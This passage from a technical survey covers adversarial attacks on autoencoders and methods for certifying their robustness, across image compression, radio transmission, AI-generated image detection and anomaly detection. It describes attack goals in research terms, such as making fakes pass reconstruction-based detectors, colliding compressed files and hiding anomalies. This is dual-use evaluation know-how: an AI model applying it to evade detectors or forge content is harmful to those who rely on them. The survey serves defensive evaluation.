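A certificate that limits how far an attack can move the reconstruction applies to targeted attacks as well as untargeted ones. With a perturbation inside the margin, an attacker cannot reliably reach any target more than r away from the clean reconstruction. If r = 8 and the target is 12 away, for example, the attack misses the target by at least 4, with at least the certified probability.

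If the certified probability is only a half, an attacker could still succeed on nearly half of the samples, and one success may be enough if the system encodes the same image many times. The guarantee does not cover targets closer than r. A changed digit in a scanned contract would probably be one of these, unless r is very small.

A certificate can also be stricter than a targeted threat requires. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can cause damage of 1.5 to model A from the earlier example, so no valid certificate can put r below 1.5. Yet the same attacker cannot reach a target only 0.3 away along the third direction. An evaluator who cares about one particular forgery would need a different proof that bounds how close any perturbation within the budget can bring the output to that target.

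### Attack and certificate side by side

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) drops the caps. Its method, CIVET, takes the lowest and highest value each pixel can have within an L-infinity budget and passes these ranges through the encoder, which gives a range for every latent mean and spread. It then finds a box in the latent space that holds, say, 95% of the codes for every mean and spread in range. For one latent number with a mean between 0 and 1 and a spread between 1 and 2, the box runs from −3.54 to 4.54. Passing this box through the decoder gives an upper limit on the reconstruction error, and training minimises that limit.

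They measured mean squared error from the original image, so their figures include the model's ordinary error. These are the results on MNIST with a budget of 0.1:

| Training | Clean error | Latent-space attack | Maximum-damage attack | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0652 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0093 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0065 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |

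The standard model is clearly fragile, since an attack raised its error to 0.0873. For the adversarially trained model, the worst case lies between 0.0102 and 0.0648, so the model may be robust or the attacks may have failed to find the worst case. For CIVET the interval is narrow, from 0.0078 to 0.0089, so a better attack could raise the error by at most 0.0011. A high certified limit may reflect a loose bound rather than a fragile model, and CIVET trains networks for which the bounding method gives tight bounds.

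On CIFAR10 with a budget of 2/255, the ranking of adversarial training and CIVET depended on the attack. Adversarial training did better than CIVET under the maximum-damage attack (0.0049 against 0.0054, where lower is better) but worse under the latent-space attack (0.0068 against 0.0053). The certified limits were 0.0167 for adversarial training and 0.0055 for CIVET. Both attacks were untargeted, since the latent-space attack, as Xu and colleagues describe it, maximises the KL divergence.

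They also retrained the capped VAEs of Barrett and colleagues. On CIFAR10 with a budget of 8/255, the capped model had a clean error of 0.0112 and a certified limit of 0.0267, compared with 0.0062 and 0.0153 for CIVET. A standard VAE had a clean error of 0.0041, so both certified models were considerably less accurate on clean images. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the capped model had a slightly better certified limit than CIVET (0.0486 against 0.0507). Training on CIFAR10 took 296 minutes for CIVET, 73 for the capped model and 45 for the standard one.

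A test on a VAE that predicts radio channels for mobile networks shows why a certificate is useful even when attack results are available. Scores are signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, so higher is better. As the attack budget rose from 15% to 20% and then 25% of the signal's average amplitude, the standard model's score under attack went from 5.35 to 14.32 and then 10.16. A larger budget cannot make the worst case milder, so either the attack failed to find the worst case at the larger budgets or the table contains an error. The certified scores fell steadily, from 4.12 to 1.28 and then −2.35.

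### Certifying a model that already exists

When retraining is not possible, *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) can certify an existing model. It runs the model on 10,000 copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others. To move this output far, an attacker has to move about half of the noisy outputs.

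The method then measures how widely the outputs scatter for a further million noisy copies and calculates a limit on the change that holds with 99% probability. For perturbations twice as long as the noise's standard deviation, it uses a ball around the returned output that contains about 98% of the noisy outputs. The certified change is three times the ball's radius.

They tested the method on autoencoders for MNIST and CIFAR10, with L2 budgets from 0.2 to 1. They measured distance with total variation, which compares differences between neighbouring pixels and ignores a uniform change in brightness. Smoothing changed the outputs by much less than the certified limit, so it did not distort them badly. But certifying an image took one to three minutes, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, not to the original autoencoder run without the noise.

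Work on all three approaches continues. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks that limit how much a change in input can change the output, describes uses beyond certification, such as guaranteeing that simulations of analogue audio circuits converge. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) extends smoothing to models with continuous outputs and uses the variance of the noisy outputs as well as their mean, but only for models that output a single number.

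The main obstacle for methods that pass ranges through a network is that the bounds loosen as the ranges widen. *Testing Between the Test Cases* therefore cuts the range into short pieces, bounds each one and keeps the worst result. This works well there because only the strength of a disturbance varies, but halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST digit would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

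## Which attack fits which use of an autoencoder?

An attack or a certificate gives a figure for one distance, and whether that distance matters depends on how the autoencoder is used. For instance, an attack that makes a compressed photograph's file many times larger may leave the picture looking perfect.

### Compression: bad pictures and large files

A learned image codec is an autoencoder that rounds the numbers in its latent code and packs them into a file. Training minimises

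$$R + \lambda D$$

where R is the expected file size, D is the distortion and λ sets the trade-off between them, as Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, explain. An attacker can try to increase either term, or can try to make the decoder produce a different picture altogether.

An untargeted attack is the right test when the concern is distorted images, because any distortion counts as harm. The test is useful even where attacks are unlikely. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025) point out in *NIC-RobustBench* that JPEG AI, the first standard for learned image compression, produces severe artefacts on some ordinary photographs, and that some of these artefacts look much like the results of an attack.

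Their benchmark covers ten families of codecs, eight attacks and six objectives, all untargeted. They score an attack by how much the codec amplifies the perturbation:

$$S(x,\, x+\delta) \;-\; S\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

f is the whole codec and S is a measure of similarity, such as VMAF, which estimates visual quality on a scale from 0 to 100. If the clean and attacked inputs have a similarity of 95 and their reconstructions have a similarity of 80, the score is 15. The table gives scores for five codecs under two objectives, both computed on brightness alone. One maximises the distance between the attacked input and its reconstruction, and the other uses the clean source image as the reference instead of the attacked input.

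| Codec | Reference: attacked input | Reference: clean source |
|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 2.1 | 7.4 |
| JPEG AI (high operation point) | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| ELIC | 9.8 | 13.2 |
| HiFiC | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| CDC | 38.0 | 40.7 |

CDC, whose decoder is a diffusion model, is by far the most fragile in both columns. But MBT-2018 is the most robust of the 13 codecs in the full table under one objective and fourth under the other, where JPEG AI is first. Bychkov and colleagues also found the MBT-2018 family the most vulnerable to attacks on file size.

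They report that larger codecs are more fragile (the rank correlation between model size and attack strength is 0.72). They also conclude that, within a family, the versions that compress most are the most robust, perhaps because blur erases the perturbation. Their detailed VMAF scores don't always support this. With the attacked input as the reference, the MBT-2018 version that compresses most scored 3.1 and the one that compresses least scored 2.0, so stronger compression went with slightly more amplification.

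These are all white-box results. Two attacks that could only query the codec did almost no damage with 10,000 queries per image. This fits Mohus and Li's finding that an attacker's knowledge of the system greatly affects how well an attack works.

*T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) calls its attack on codecs targeted, but the target is a level of quality rather than a particular picture. In the terms used here, it is an untargeted attack that runs until the damage reaches a set level. On three codecs, the typical change to an input pixel was at most 0.003, while the typical error in the output was at least 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. The output error is measured from the original image, so it includes the codec's ordinary error.

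To test for inflated files, the evaluator has to maximise file size directly. *MALICE* (2022) introduced attacks that do this with little effect on the reconstruction, and Kalmykov and colleagues cite increases of up to 56 times. A maximum-damage score would miss this harm to whoever pays for storage and bandwidth.

Codecs also feed pictures to other programs. Bychkov and colleagues passed reconstructions of attacked images to an image classifier, and its accuracy changed by less than 5 percentage points for 34 of 38 codec versions. In the worst case, a version of QRes-VAE, it fell by 19 points. The small changes are weak evidence that such pipelines are safe, because the attacks were designed to degrade the picture, not to change the classifier's answer. An evaluator who cares about the classifier's answer should design the attack to change it.

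### Compression: a different picture

The altered kitten picture in Kos and colleagues' bandwidth example is a substitution, which calls for a targeted attack. *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* (2021) describes such an attack on codecs, with the same objective as Kos and colleagues' output-space attack. It also describes a version that restricts the target to one region of the picture. This version suits forging a contract, where the attacker wants to change a single digit without altering the rest of the page. The evaluator can measure the distance to the target within that region, where a success is easy to see.

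Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, set the stricter goal of altering one image until its compressed file matched another image's bit for bit. Such a collision matters if a system signs or hashes the compressed file, since one signature would then cover two different pictures. The table gives their success rates as ranges over three sets of photographs.

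| Quality setting | Two simpler codecs | Scale hyperprior codec |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5–33% |
| 2 | 100% | 4–17% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 32–94% | 0% |
| 5 and above | 0% | 0% |

The attack never worked on ordinary JPEG. These learned codecs compress more than JPEG only at settings below 5, so the weakness appears where people have most reason to use them. But the attack left visible noise. The altered images had an average MS-SSIM of 0.71 to 0.75 with the images they started from.

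Two standard attacks, limited to perturbations of about the same visibility, scored 0% on every codec at every setting. An evaluator who had tried only those attacks would have reported that the codecs were completely robust.

Madden and colleagues argue that a more sensitive encoder resists collisions better, whereas less sensitive encoders score better on untargeted tests. Their proof shows less than this, because it only gives a lower bound on the distance between two colliding images, and a larger maximum stretch factor weakens that bound. A second theorem is more useful. It gives an upper bound on the distance, using a constant that grows as the encoder's *smallest* stretch factor shrinks. If an encoder almost ignores some direction, images far apart along it can share a file. Collisions therefore depend on the directions that the encoder suppresses. Untargeted damage depends on those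 that it amplifies, so raising the largest stretch factor would make the codec more fragile without necessarily preventing collisions.

Madden and colleagues also propose a defence: running parts of the codec at lower numerical precision. In their tests, this cut the attack's success rate to zero. But they had noticed earlier that reduced precision stopped the files from matching exactly even when the attack brought the latent codes as close together as at full precision. The decoder would probably still produce something very like the target picture, so the defence may protect a signature on the compressed file but not a person viewing the decoded picture.

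### Transmission: how much power does an attack need?

Semantic communication replaces the separate compression and error-correction stages of a radio link with one autoencoder. The encoder turns an image directly into radio symbols, the channel adds noise, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the noisy symbols. An attacker with a transmitter can add a perturbation to the received signal, but a larger perturbation takes more transmission power.

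In *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) look for the least power an untargeted attack needs to push the distortion past a threshold, rather than the most distortion it can cause at a given power. This test suits a link that has to deliver a usable picture.

One study compared a learned system with classical ones that had the same bandwidth and transmission power. For small colour photographs from CIFAR10, an attack had to cause a typical error of about 0.18 per pixel. The strongest attack on the learned system needed a power of 0.11 to do this, about 14 times the 0.0075 needed against a classical system. For a second task, in which a phone reports the state of the radio channel to a base station, the ratio was 16.

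Their explanation is that training with channel noise forces the decoder to be smooth. If G is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a change, D* the threshold for the squared error, N the number of symbols and σ² the noise power per symbol, the attacker needs a power of at least

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{D^*}}{G} - \sqrt{N\sigma^2}\right)^2$$

With √D* = 9, G = 3 and √(Nσ²) = 1, this is 4. A decoder with G = 1.5 would raise it to 25. (The derivation treats the autoencoder as perfect in the absence of noise, so for a real one the bound is only approximate.)

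The factor of 14 depends on the threshold. A classical link corrects every error up to a certain point and then fails abruptly, and the attack on it stops when the error correction fails. That attack would need about the same power for any threshold between the link's ordinary error and its error at failure. The learned system degrades gradually, so an attack needs less power to reach a lower threshold. If the quality standard is strict enough, the classical system could be harder to attack than the learned one, and a plot of attack power against threshold would show where this happens.

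The ratio also compares two different kinds of attack. The attack on the learned system can follow gradients, while the attack on the classical one requires a search tailored to its error-correcting code. Either attack may have missed a smaller perturbation, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

Zhang and colleagues motivate their work with errors of meaning, such as a vehicle misidentifying a pedestrian, but their threshold measures only distortion. Testing for such errors would require a targeted attack. Their result also does not cover an attacker who alters the image before transmission, because the perturbation is added after the encoder.

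### Detecting AI-generated images

Some detectors of AI-generated images rely on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, for instance, reconstructs that generator's own images more accurately than it reconstructs photographs, so the detector labels an image as generated if the error is low. An attacker who wants a generated image to pass as real has to raise the error. Any sufficiently inaccurate reconstruction will do, so the attack is untargeted with respect to the reconstruction, even though the attacker wants a specific verdict from the detector.

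Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested this on three detectors, with 300 generated images and 100 photographs. One of their objectives moves the latent code as far as possible from its clean value, and the other increases the distance between the attacked image and its reconstruction. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random photograph gets a higher error than a random fake, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Under L-infinity budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, the score generally fell to 0.5 or below. Below 0.5, fakes usually get higher errors than photographs, so the detector ranks them as more likely to be real.

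Attacking the reconstruction error directly worked better than attacking the latent code but left more visible traces. For one detector, AUROC under the latent-space attack levelled off at about 0.4, then rose slightly as the budget grew. That detector subtracts the error on a blurred copy of the image from the error on the image itself, and a larger shift in the code need not widen that difference.

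The attacks also worked when the detector used a different autoencoder from the attacker's, and after ordinary compression or blurring. One of the three detectors, however, has an optional second score, which measures how well the generator's denoiser handles the latent code. On 100 generated images, this score became more reliable as the perturbation grew, because the attack pushed the codes away from those the generator normally produces. The score helped much less against the attack on the reconstruction error.

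Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, computed the attack directly against the detector's decision about whether an image was real or generated. They tested three detectors and four image generators, making generated images look real and photographs look generated. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to nearly 0% in every case, compared with 50% for guessing, so the attack reversed almost every decision.

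Jiang and colleagues built perturbations on one detector and tested them on another that used a different method and different training data. Average accuracy was about 50%, and the second detector tended to put every attacked image in the same class. Accuracy is 50% whether that class is "real", which lets every fake pass, or "generated", which lets none pass, so an evaluator should report the two kinds of error separately.

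Standard defences helped little. After training on attacked images, one detector was 0% to 3% accurate under attack, while another was 23% to 90% accurate, depending on the generator. Cleaning images with a diffusion model before detection lowered accuracy to between 51% and 63% even without an attack, because it removed the small errors the detectors rely on.

### Anomaly detection: keeping the error low

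An anomaly detector reads the same error the other way round. Engineers train an autoencoder on normal data only, so that it rebuilds normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly, and a high error raises an alarm. An attacker who wants to cause false alarms has to raise the error on normal inputs, much as in the attacks on image detectors. Usually, though, the more serious threat is an abnormal input that passes unnoticed, for which the attacker has to keep the error low:

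$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le c} \; \| f(x+\delta) - (x+\delta) \|$$

An attacker who wants to hide an anomaly from an autoencoder-based detector needs a targeted attack with an unusual target, a faithful reconstruction of the abnormal input. If the autoencoder output a normal picture instead, that picture would differ from the input and set off the alarm. The perturbation budget must be too small to remove the abnormality itself.

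A maximum-damage score says little about this threat. Let r be the abnormal input minus its reconstruction. If the autoencoder is roughly linear nearby, with Jacobian J, a perturbation moves the output by Jδ but changes the error to

$$r + (I - J)\,\delta$$

where I is the identity matrix. Damage depends only on the length of Jδ, whereas the attacker needs (I − J)δ to point against r.

For example, take two detectors whose inputs have two directions, an abnormal input that both rebuild with an error of 3 along the second direction, and an alarm threshold of 2. Neither output responds to changes along the second direction. In detector E, a change of 1 along the first direction moves the output by 4.12 along the same direction. In detector F, it moves the output by 1 along the first direction and by 4 along the second. The attacker has an L2 budget of 0.5:

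| | Maximum damage | Lowest error the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Detector E | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| Detector F | 2.06 | 0.94 |

E and F have the same damage score, but only F lets the abnormal input through. In E, the attacker can at best reduce the abnormality itself by 0.5.

Damage scores usually come from normal test images, but an attacker who wants to hide an anomaly starts from an abnormal input, where training has done little to control the autoencoder's behavior. Attacks built for another purpose can also make an input easier to detect, as when Kuzina and colleagues' targeted attacks on NVAE raised the anomaly score.

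One half of the experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes close to this case. AEROBLADE, one of the detectors they attacked, uses only an autoencoder's reconstruction error and a threshold. The attack had to lower a photograph's high error to make AEROBLADE label it as generated. The test sets held 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images each, so an accuracy near 0% means the attack brought nearly all the photographs below the threshold, with no pixel changed by more than 8/255.

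This shows that small perturbations can lower a reconstruction error as well as raise it, but it probably overstates the danger to a typical anomaly detector. The errors for photographs and generated images differ only slightly, so a small shift is enough to change the classification. The error for a cracked machine part may exceed the alarm threshold by a much wider margin. The evaluator should start from real anomalies, minimise their error within the perturbation budget, and count how many fall below the deployed threshold.

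| Use | Harm | Fitting attack | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Distorted picture | Untargeted, on the reconstruction | Damage at several budgets, with clean error |
| Compression | Substituted content | Targeted, on the whole picture or one region | Distance to the codec's reconstruction of the target, or share of identical files |
| Compression | Inflated file | Untargeted, on file size | Growth in bits per pixel |
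| Transmission | Unusable picture | Smallest perturbation that passes a distortion threshold | Attack power at several thresholds |
| Detecting generated images | Fake passes as real | Raise the reconstruction error of a fake | Share of fakes accepted |
| Anomaly detection | Missed anomaly | Lower the reconstruction error of an abnormal input | Share of anomalies missed |
| Anomaly detection | False alarm | Raise the reconstruction error of a normal input | Share of normal inputs flagged |
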